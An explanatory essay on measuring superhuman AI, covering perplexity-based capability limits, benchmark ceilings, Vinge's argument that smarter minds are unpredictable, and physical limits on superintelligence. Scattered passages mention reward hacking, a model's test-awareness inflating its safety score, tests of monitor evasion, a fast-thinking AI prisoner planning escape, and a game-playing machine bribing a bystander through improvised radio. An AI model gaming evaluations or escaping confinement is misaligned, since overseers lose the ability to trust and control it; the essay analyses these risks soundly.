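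Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as the measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be.

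A limit of this kind needs a measure that ranks models correctly. It also needs to show where people stand.

### What perplexity measures

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives a probability to everything that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. Take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative of its natural logarithm, and average the results over all *N* tokens in the text:

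log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token | the tokens before it)

Suppose a model gave the four correct tokens of a phrase probabilities of 90%, 90%, 50% and 10%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.80. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity, here about 2.2. The model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

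Natural logarithms give a result in nats per token. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, uses base-2 logarithms, which give bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats. The unit doesn't affect which model ranks higher, but it changes what each number means. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists Pachocki's main values, and the calculations in the table assume they are in nats.

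| | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | 1.31 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | 1.10 |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 |

If the values were in bits, GPT-3.5 would already have given the typical correct token a 50% chance.

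The small steps between models compound over a passage. Over 100 tokens, GPT-4 would give the correct text a probability about 3,000 times higher than GPT-3.5 would, and the model at 0.76 would give it a probability about 3.3 million times higher than GPT-4 would.

Prediction is also equivalent to compression. Greene explains that a computer with a model that gives a token probability *p* can store that token in about −log₂ *p* bits. With the model at 0.76, the computer could therefore store the same text in about 16% less space than with GPT-4. This ratio is meaningful because log-perplexity has a true zero, but it measures storage space, and nobody has shown that intelligence rises in proportion.

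There is good reason to expect some connection between prediction and capability. To predict the number after "total" at the bottom of a bill, a model has to add up the items. To predict the next line of a working program, it helps to know what the program is for. Many other tokens depend on arbitrary choices, such as what a programmer named a variable. No mind could predict all of those, so the lowest possible score is above zero, and nobody knows what it is for OpenAI's test.

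That test consists of computer code kept out of the models' training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI admits the amount of text is small. He also mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how the company divides text into tokens. Suppose a model scores 0.91 nats per token on a file of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 910 nats. If a new scheme divides the same file into 900 longer tokens, the same total gives 1.01 nats per token, and the model appears to have got worse. This effect could hide some real progress between the two models.

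### Where people fall on the scale

Buck Shlegeris and colleagues compared people with language models in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). One experiment measured how often the first guess at the next token was right, and the other estimated perplexity. People did worse in both than even small models such as GPT-3 Ada, then the smallest GPT-3 model OpenAI offered.

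A person's perplexity is hard to measure, since nobody can give a separate probability to each of tens of thousands of possible tokens. People would also improve with practice, and models get an enormous amount of it. But the result on first guesses also favors the models. Machines had passed people on this scale before GPT-3.5 existed, with a model that could not reliably add two three-digit numbers.

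Performance above the human level at predicting text is therefore very weak evidence of general ability. Perplexity is also an odd choice for limiting how far AI may exceed people, because every model on OpenAI's graph probably already predicts text better than they do. The comparison with IQ doesn't help, because an IQ ranks someone among other people, while a log-perplexity of 0.76 describes performance on one collection of code. Relating that figure to human ability requires finding out what models at that level can do and comparing those abilities with people's.

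Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the graph. Pachocki forecasts that transformative abilities will come in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but does not say what they will be.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own record of pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees with Pachocki that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool for tasks such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees several problems with using it as a limit.

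The two companies' loss figures are not on the same scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company uses its own data and units, so one can compare only the shapes of their curves. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, gives Claude 1 a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4, with a loss of 0.91, in the same month, but the difference doesn't mean that Claude 1 was three times better at prediction. To find a common limit, every company would have to measure loss on the same text and keep that text out of its training data.

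Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This stage has taught recent models to reason at length before they answer. The table shows how much difference reinforcement learning can make, using figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts. The last column gives the model's score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Higher scores are better.

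| Model | Pretraining loss, in its developer's units | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores higher on the index. If loss and the index count as two tasks, neither GPT-4.5 nor o3 dominates the other. Mowshowitz says GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also had similar perplexity, despite almost three years of progress between them.

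The agreement is much better among Anthropic's models of 2026. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven of them, including three unreleased ones, and loss and the index give the same order for 20 of the 21 possible pairs. In the remaining pair, an unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 but also a lower index score. Part of this agreement must arise because later models tend to improve on both measures. Still, perplexity seems to rank models fairly well when they have had similar training after pretraining, and badly otherwise.

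The relation between the two measures also changes over time. 机器之心 reports a finding by METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about four to ten times faster since the start of 2026. The capability index has not sped up nearly as much. Either the recent gains in prediction improved ability less than earlier gains did, or the index doesn't measure some of the improvement.

Kaplan also objects that once loss became a limit, a developer could make its loss look worse without making the finished product worse, for example by changing how fast the model learns near the end of pretraining. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a forum post from the end of November. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing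 one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, though it could be arbitrarily capable. Ability on a broad set of tests is harder to disguise, because the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

He also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with more intensive reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Among four recent models, the larger ones did better in Anthropic's automated tests for bad behaviour, with scores ranging from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). Kaplan calls this result preliminary. The largest model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

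Pachocki can reply that the alternatives have faults too. Perplexity doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as most tests do, and a company can measure it before the riskier stage of training begins. It is also a better measure than the amount of computing power used in training, which several current laws use. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws on frontier AI, even though some of them were the most capable models of their time.

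Kaplan proposes tracking several measures together: loss as an early warning, a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit may not need to combine these into one number. A rule could set a separate threshold for each measure and require a pause when a model crosses any of them, so nobody would have to decide how many index points a given change in loss is worth.

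### How much a limit on perplexity would leave out

Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much models improve when perplexity stays the same. He measured the log-perplexity of the pretrained model behind each of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, adjusting for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's index score from its log-perplexity and release date. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

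At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result barely changed when Ivanov measured perplexity on web pages instead of code, which is some evidence against the criticism that newer models look better on OpenAI's graph only because companies now train them on more code.

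If these figures also held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov acknowledges that it might slow progress much less, because companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. The 19 models came from developers who were free to improve both.

### How the Epoch index works

These comparisons all treat the Epoch Capabilities Index as the better measure of ability. It comes from Epoch AI and builds on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that examiners developed so that they could compare people who had sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*. Each test has a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which describes how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

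score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the known results. Apart from the slope, the formula is the same as Elo's, with tests in place of opponents. Two models can be compared without taking the same tests, just as two chess players can be compared without playing each other. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, a model's score can be estimated from any subset of the tests. An old model that took only easy tests and a new one that took only hard tests can therefore be placed on the same scale, as long as enough models in between took some of both.

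The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as Celsius set his by the freezing and boiling points of water. A ten-point lead is half the gap between those two models, which came out fourteen months apart. On any one test, ten more points always multiply the odds of success by the same factor, but the factor differs from test to test.

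The scores look like IQs but are unrelated to them. The sample includes no people, so 100 isn't the human average and no score marks the human level. If people took the tests, their results might not fit the formula, which assumes that all test takers find the same tests hard. Results on Google's exam of easy questions suggested that people and models find different things hard.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as before. Comparing growth rates requires an interval scale, and the index is one only if its formula describes the tests correctly. Stretching the upper part of the scale would change the size of the speed-up without changing any model's rank. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task models can complete also sped up in 2024, by about 40%. That measure rests on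 different assumptions, so the speed-up probably isn't just a product of the index's formula.

The scores have wide margins of error. At the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4. GPT-5.2 was third with 152 and a range of 149 to 157, so it was unclear which of the two was ahead. Scores also depend on the choice of tests. According to the notes page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

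### What a single score leaves out

The index gives each model a single capability score, so two models with the same score should do equally well on any test. Epoch AI's own factor analysis suggests that this isn't quite true, because it found a second, weaker pattern that sets the Claude models apart. Most benchmarks also use questions with definite answers that a computer can mark, so a model could do very well on them and still be poor at picking out the results a colleague needs to hear about.

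Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, in the company's own research, Claude can be far above the human level when someone else has set the goal, but is still well behind people at choosing which goals to pursue. When asked to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run four times faster.

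Anthropic also tested a smaller kind of judgement, the choice of what to do next. It took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and asked several models what they would do instead. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This doesn't show that the model has better judgement than people, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

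Whether a model is above the human level also depends on what is measured. A model from 2020 was better than humans at next-token prediction, but Anthropic still placed its 2026 models below humans at choosing research goals.

### Where the scales run out

A test distinguishes poorly between models that score near its maximum. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1 in the formula behind the index. A model at 140 scores 50%, and models at 150, 160, 170 and 180 score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The strongest two models are as far apart on the index as the weakest two, but their scores differ by 3 percentage points rather than 23, so a few chance errors could hide the difference.

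Mistakes in the marking scheme lower the ceiling further, because a model that knows more than the examiners loses marks wherever it is right and they are wrong. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, was a standard test for several years. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% would be a sign of cheating.

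METR's time horizons seemed to avoid a ceiling because they measure ability in hours. METR times skilled professionals on tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Anthropic gives a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. The horizon has lately doubled about every four months.

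For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. In their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) described such abilities as "getting harder to measure". If the four-month doubling had continued from April, the horizon would have been about 64 hours by December. To time one task of that length, METR would have to pay a professional for eight working days, and it needs many tasks and several people for each. More money wouldn't help with tasks that no person can complete, because they have no human completion time to measure.

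Genewein and colleagues say that designing a finite test of general superhuman intelligence is an unsolved problem. Their own ten-year test illustrates the difficulty, because nobody could assemble all the experts and wait for them to finish.

Examiners can still avoid the ceiling when testing some abilities. They can build a question backwards from its answer, as Hernández-Orallo does with sequences. For example, they can use a computer to multiply two 500-digit prime numbers, then ask a machine to recover the primes from the product. They couldn't solve this problem themselves, but they can check the answer instantly and make the next problem harder by adding digits. Examiners can also have systems compete against each other, as in chess, which requires no human player and has no maximum score.

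Both methods can measure machines above the human level, but only on narrow abilities. A machine that factors huge numbers may do nothing else well. Contests need rules that settle who won, and they can miss blind spots like KataGo's. Research judgement has no such rules and no answer to check. Anthropic graded its models' suggested next steps with a Claude model that knew how each session had turned out, which works only after someone has finished the session.

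## Vernor Vinge's argument that a smarter mind cannot be predicted

A test can show how capable a system is without showing what it will do next. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, came to believe that people cannot predict what a mind smarter than theirs will do. He ran into this problem while trying to write stories about such minds.

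### From a rejected story to the 1993 essay

In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vinge planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that his younger sister found the plot dull apart from the part about a chimpanzee. He decided to write the chimpanzee's story first and save "the important story", with a human hero, for later. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, published the first story, "Bookworm, Run!", in 1966. Norman, the chimpanzee, can call up everything in the US government's files and struggles to pick out the facts he needs. The link has raised him only to human intelligence, so Vinge could imagine how he would think.

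Vinge never wrote the important story. He once tried a similar one, and Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told this anecdote in a 1987 collection, and the web page *Vinge law* reproduces it. He concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. His later novels take place in a galaxy where the maximum intelligence of any mind, including an artificial one, decreases toward the centre. Vinge told the magazine Strange Horizons that readers of technically careful science fiction can often spot the device that keeps superhuman minds out of the way.

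Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025) calls Campbell's objection silly because his magazine described space travel decades before NASA existed. A writer can describe a moon landing without knowing how to design the rocket, and can likewise describe what a superhuman mind achieves. But Campbell's objection applies when readers want to follow that mind's reasoning, because the writer then has to supply it.

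Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that everyone else would face the writers' problem too. He expected technology to create minds more intelligent than humans, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". He said that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had already begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". People now often call this limit a horizon, a word the essay doesn't use. Orban uses the image of an "event horizon" in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* when describing a 2008 interview with Vinge.

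Vinge stated the limit more strongly at some times than at others. In a 2005 talk, Vinge said that what lies beyond the Singularity is "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before", which still allows for less reliable forecasts. Two years later, in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge said that later events are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". Yet in the 1993 essay itself, Vinge predicted that superhuman minds will exchange information much faster than people can speak, and that they will be able to copy and merge parts of themselves. Vinge was also sure that people could not keep them confined.

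### The argument step by step

Vinge's essay relies mostly on comparisons with animals and on the speed of technological change. The argument now called Vinge's Principle is tighter. Arbital's example of Deep Blue relies on it, and it works equally well for Stockfish:

1. Suppose a spectator could predict every move that Stockfish would make in any position.
2. The spectator could then play those moves.
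3. Anyone who always plays Stockfish's moves plays as well as Stockfish.
4. But the spectator does not play as well as Stockfish.

It follows that the spectator cannot predict every move.

The second step holds only if the hard part is deciding what to do. Anyone can predict that a champion sprinter will run straight to the finish line, but that doesn't make them as fast as the sprinter. The argument also assumes that the spectator works unaided. Someone with an identical copy of Stockfish on a laptop could predict its moves, and could play as well by using the laptop. Prediction is therefore impossible only for someone less able to work out the moves than the program is.

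Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which would involve more than speed. To illustrate the weak form, he imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Every minute of the jailers' time gives the prisoner almost two years to plan an escape. With enough time the jailers could reach the same conclusions, but the prisoner would have acted on them long before then. Extra time might not help at all against a strongly superhuman mind. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight.

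Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the argument as an impossibility proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" a system's specific actions, even if we know its ultimate goals. The proof rules out predicting every decision correctly, but Yampolskiy accepts that people may still do better than chance.

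Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow from the proof. Safety depends on what a system's actions lead to, and people can sometimes be certain about something that all the possible actions have in common. Nobody can list Stockfish's next forty moves, but a chess server that rejects illegal moves guarantees that they will all be legal. Guaranteeing anything about a system that acts in the wider world is far harder. Yampolskiy may be right that nobody will manage it, but that claim needs a separate argument.

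As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. Even a very weak player would break this rule by choosing moves at random. The program that attacked KataGo also breaks it, because it surprised a far stronger player. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) explains such cases more generally by noting that a system less competent than people overall may still surprise them by searching among options they find hard to explore.

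### Unsure of every move and confident of the result

Yudkowsky accepts that people can't predict a smarter mind's exact actions, but argues that they can still know something about it. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) asks what a weak chess player means by believing that Garry Kasparov is better than Mr. G, an ordinary grandmaster. The weak player can only guess either man's next move by picking whichever looks best, so the guess is the same for both. Believing that Kasparov is better changes only the prediction of who will win.

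Suppose the stronger player in a game makes 40 moves, each chosen from about 30 legal ones. A spectator who knows only the rules has a one in 30 chance of guessing each move, and about a one in 10^59 chance of guessing all 40. Even a spectator with a 50% chance of guessing each move would get them all right only about once in a trillion games. Yet either spectator could reasonably give the stronger player a 99% chance of winning, which is roughly what an 800-point lead in Elo ratings would justify if draws were rare.

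The first spectator's uncertainty is about 4.9 bits for each move, or 196 bits over the whole sequence, but only about 0.08 bits for whether the stronger player will win. An enormous number of different games end with the same winner, so the spectator can predict the winner without knowing which game will be played.

The spectator should expect a random player to lose, even when the guesses about each move are the same for that player and the strong one. Suppose, as a simplification, that exactly one of the 30 moves keeps the win at each turn and every other move loses. A spectator who can't tell which move is right gives each one a probability of one in 30 for both players. The strong player finds the right move every time, but a player who rolls a 30-sided die finds it 40 times in a row only about once in 10^59 games.

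That probability describes how the player with the die chooses moves, but for the strong player it describes only the spectator's ignorance. A spectator with unlimited computing power could find the winning moves and would then make different predictions for the two players. As Arbital explains, a spectator who lacks that power can know that a player will find good moves without knowing which moves are good.

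*Belief in Intelligence* also gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor can't predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident if the drive started from a different house. This confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants to get the visitor there, can plan a route, and knows the city.

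We can predict little from a system's skill unless we also know its goal. If someone had paid Kasparov to lose, his skill would not have made a win more likely. Yampolskiy points out that in many real cases people may know a system's goal only vaguely, for example "make the world better". Two equally able systems could pursue such a goal in very different ways.

The system must also be strong in the domain where people want to predict the result. A long record of winning at chess is good evidence that a system will win its next game, but much weaker evidence that it will negotiate a treaty well. How well success in one domain predicts success in another depends on whether the abilities involved share an underlying cause, and benchmark scores haven't settled whether they do. A prediction based on a known goal and a strong record can still be wrong, as when KataGo lost to a program trained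 to attack it.

Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing remarkable in predicting a result without predicting the steps. One observed that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom, although nobody can predict how it will bounce on the way. Another cited a thermostat set to 20 °C. The room's temperature is easy to predict, but when the heating comes on depends on the weather and how many people are in the room.

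A third reader noted that someone who knew the probability of every bounce could work out that the pinball would reach the bottom. But the probabilities that a spectator gives to Kasparov's moves aren't enough to predict a win, because the spectator must also know that he is trying to win. The thermostat is more like Kasparov than the pinball is, since it adjusts what it does to reach a fixed result. It also shows that we can sometimes predict a result without understanding any mind, as long as the system has reliably reached that result before. Similarly, a dog can learn when its owner comes home without knowing what a job is.

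### What the argument leaves open

The four steps rule out predicting every move, but not predicting most of them. Suppose a spectator has a 90% chance of predicting each move of a much stronger player. The chance of predicting all 40 moves in a game is only about 1.5%. On average, the spectator would choose a different move four times per game, and a single bad mistake can lose the game. The spectator could therefore predict 90% of the stronger player's moves and still lose nearly every game.

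Some moves are easy for anyone to predict. If a chess player is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it with certainty. If one player captures a queen and the other can safely recapture, the recapture is almost as predictable. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the basic strategies can force a draw, so even a superintelligence couldn't beat them on the board.

Yudkowsky warns that even in this last example, a machine might use its circuits as a radio, reach the internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. Although the game is simple, the machine could act on the complex world around it. People can be sure that a choice is forced only if they have thought of all the alternatives, which is much easier on a board with nine squares than in a war or a market.

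Noughts and crosses also shows that a player can't always predict an equally skilled opponent. A perfect player can start in any square and still draw, so another perfect player can't know which square it will choose. Failing to predict someone is therefore not evidence that they are smarter.

In a comment on *Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a reader imagines Kasparov predicting his own play by stating, for every position, how likely he would be to make each move. A computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. The reader asks whether Kasparov could beat the computer. Another reader expected that he could, because the computer would occasionally make a mistake. If Kasparov gave the move he would actually choose a probability of 95% each time, the computer would choose differently about twice in 40 moves.

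Recognising a good move is often easier than finding it. A player who would never have found a five-move checkmate can follow it on the board and confirm that it works. Similarly, people can sometimes judge a smarter system's choices after it has made them. They still can't predict its exact move, because several moves may win and they would have to know which one the system would choose. But they can set a lower limit on how well it will do. If a weak player sees a way to force checkmate in two moves, a much stronger player who wants to win should do at least as well.

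Writers use the same difference between finding and recognising. *Vinge law* lists three methods from Yudkowsky's guide to writing intelligent characters. An author can choose problems that the character can solve, plant the means of solving them in earlier chapters, and decide that a clever-looking plan will work. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. These methods make a character quicker or luckier than its author, but Yudkowsky thinks they add only a limited amount of intelligence.

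The argument applies at any level of intelligence, not just above the human level. A club player can't predict all of Magnus Carlsen's moves, and Carlsen can't predict all of Stockfish's. Most people already depend on doctors and engineers whose decisions they could not have predicted. If being unable to predict more capable minds were enough to make the future unknowable, it would have been unknowable long before computers.

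A patient who can't judge a surgeon's decision can ask another surgeon, but once a machine surpasses every human, there may be no human expert to consult about its decisions. People would have to rely on its results, on tests, or on other machines.

Vinge also expected a break because progress would be so fast. Like Good, he expected an intelligence explosion, and he thought that developments people had placed a million years away would probably arrive within a century. In his 2005 talk, he contrasted a transition that takes years with one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours. People could correct their forecasts during the slower transition, but during the faster one, forecasts could fail even if each change were easy to understand. This argument is reasonable if progress becomes that fast, but it doesn't follow from our inability to predict a better chess player.

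### Options that people would not recognise

A spectator at a chess game can list every legal move, including the one that will be played, but lacks the skill to judge them. In a harder case, which Yudkowsky calls strong cognitive uncontainability, a system uses facts that people don't know to make plans that they wouldn't recognise in advance as successful.

His example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to bring cool water from a river and run it over nearby surfaces. But if they saw a sketch of an air conditioner, without an explanation or a chance to see it running, they would not realise that it could cool anything.

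The evidence that such plans exist comes from history, since the chess argument works even when everyone can see all the options. Yampolskiy quotes an argument from Arbital that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated what people in the 20th would be able to do, although both belonged to the same species. It would be surprising if we were the first generation to know all the relevant laws of nature. Arbital also mentions human psychology, a complicated field in which people have often been surprised by new ways to exploit one another's weaknesses.

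This is good evidence that there are options nobody has thought of. It is weaker evidence about how many remain or where they are, since some fields are much better understood than others. It also shows that a difference in knowledge can be enough to make an option unrecognisable, since a 20th-century engineer need not have been cleverer than a 10th-century scholar to build something the scholar couldn't have recognised. So one human can have options that another couldn't recognise, as well as make moves the other couldn't predict.

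The people in Yudkowsky's example lack both an explanation and a demonstration. They would feel the cold air if someone switched on the air conditioner, and they could probably understand the sketch if someone taught them how a fluid absorbs heat when it evaporates, though that might take some time. The example therefore supports only the conclusion that people may be unable to judge a plan from its description alone.

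That could still be a serious problem for anyone who has to approve a plan before a smarter system carries it out. People can try an air conditioner and switch it off, but they may be unable to recall a new organism after releasing it. A demonstration comes too late for a plan that can't be undone, so people would need an explanation they could follow and check.

Vinge's comparison with the flatworm implies a much stronger claim, that humans could never understand some things, just as a flatworm could never understand opera. The history of inventions can't support this claim, because people did eventually understand air conditioners. The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher Colin McGinn disagree about whether any idea is permanently beyond human understanding. The prediction argument can't settle their dispute, since a chess player can fail to foresee a move and still understand it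 once someone explains it.

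## Physical and mathematical limits, and what can still be predicted

People who can't predict a smarter mind's choices can still rule some things out, because physics and mathematics constrain every mind. Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they describe six kinds of limit on it.

| Limit | What it means |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | No signal travels faster than light, so a question sent to Mars takes at least six minutes to bring back an answer. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, a maximum speed of computation, and a maximum amount of information that a given space and energy can hold. |
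| Real time | Living things, economies and the weather change at their own pace. Unless a system can simulate them accurately, it has to wait to see what happens. |
| Manipulating matter | Some arrangements of matter are logically possible, but nobody could make them with finite space and energy. Making the others still takes time, energy and materials. |
| Ignorance | No system can observe everything, and every measurement has finite precision. This restricts what a system can predict or control. |
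| Computational complexity | For some problems, the number of steps grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish the large cases. |
| Logic | No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that covers ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements without a proof. |

They also treat AIXI as an upper bound on how much any system can learn, on average, from a given amount of data.

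### Forecasting and searching

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose the error in a temperature forecast starts at 0.1 °C and doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 3.2 °C. That takes five doublings, so the forecast lasts ten days. Instruments a thousand times more precise would reduce the starting error to 0.0001 °C. The error would then need about ten more doublings, which extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

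Forecasting the temperature on a particular day a year ahead would require a starting error about 10^55 times smaller than 3.2 °C. The random movement of air molecules alone produces far larger differences. In the real atmosphere, small errors also grow faster than large ones, so better instruments would probably improve forecasts less than this example suggests.

Brute-force search, which tries every possibility, has similar arithmetic. With *n* yes-or-no choices there are 2^*n* combinations, so each extra choice doubles the work. A computer that can check a trillion combinations can handle about 40 choices, and one a thousand times more powerful can handle about 50.

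| Improvement in measurement or computing | Extra days of forecast | Extra yes-or-no choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 20 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 times | 40 | 20 |
| 1,000,000,000 times | 60 | 30 |

All the computing power in the universe could not crack a 2048-bit key for RSA, a common form of encryption, by brute force. MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives this extreme case in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

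### Ways around the limits

Cracking an RSA key means finding the two prime factors of a very large number, and there are much better methods than brute force. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number of this kind. Trying every possible divisor could have taken more than 10^124 steps. Chess programs avoid brute force too. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute force fails in almost every realistic domain, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently, for example by learning to estimate who is winning without playing out every continuation.

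Even the claim that efficient methods don't exist may be wrong. The exponential time hypothesis holds that, for a standard family of puzzles made of yes-or-no choices, even the best method needs exponentially many steps in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention candidate refutations that AI systems produced in 2026. If the hypothesis is false, extra computing power could help much more than the table suggests. For example, if the best method took 2^√*n* steps, a thousandfold increase from 2^40 to 2^50 steps would raise *n* from 1,600 to 2,500. So some supposed limits on superintelligence are conjectures that a more capable system might disprove.

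Where a complexity limit does hold, it is often a worst-case bound, which means it applies to the hardest examples of a problem. The examples people care about may be easier, or an approximate answer may be enough. Finding the shortest route through a thousand addresses, and proving that it is the shortest, can take a lot of computing. But ordinary programs quickly find routes within a few per cent of the best, which is good enough for a delivery driver.

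Chaos also leaves some useful prediction and control possible. A system that can't forecast rain for a particular day next year can still predict that July will be warmer than January, and it can build a roof that keeps rain out whenever it falls. It can also control things that it couldn't predict if it left them alone. A broom balanced on a fingertip soon falls over because any tilt grows, but someone who keeps correcting the tilt can hold it upright without forecasting where it would have fallen.

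The physical limits are also far above what people can do. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, that power is theoretically enough to erase nearly 7 × 10^21 bits per second. By a common rough estimate, brain cells exchange around 10^15 signals per second, several million times fewer. The comparison is loose, since one signal may be equivalent to many bit erasures, but it gives no reason to think that physics limits intelligence to near the human level.

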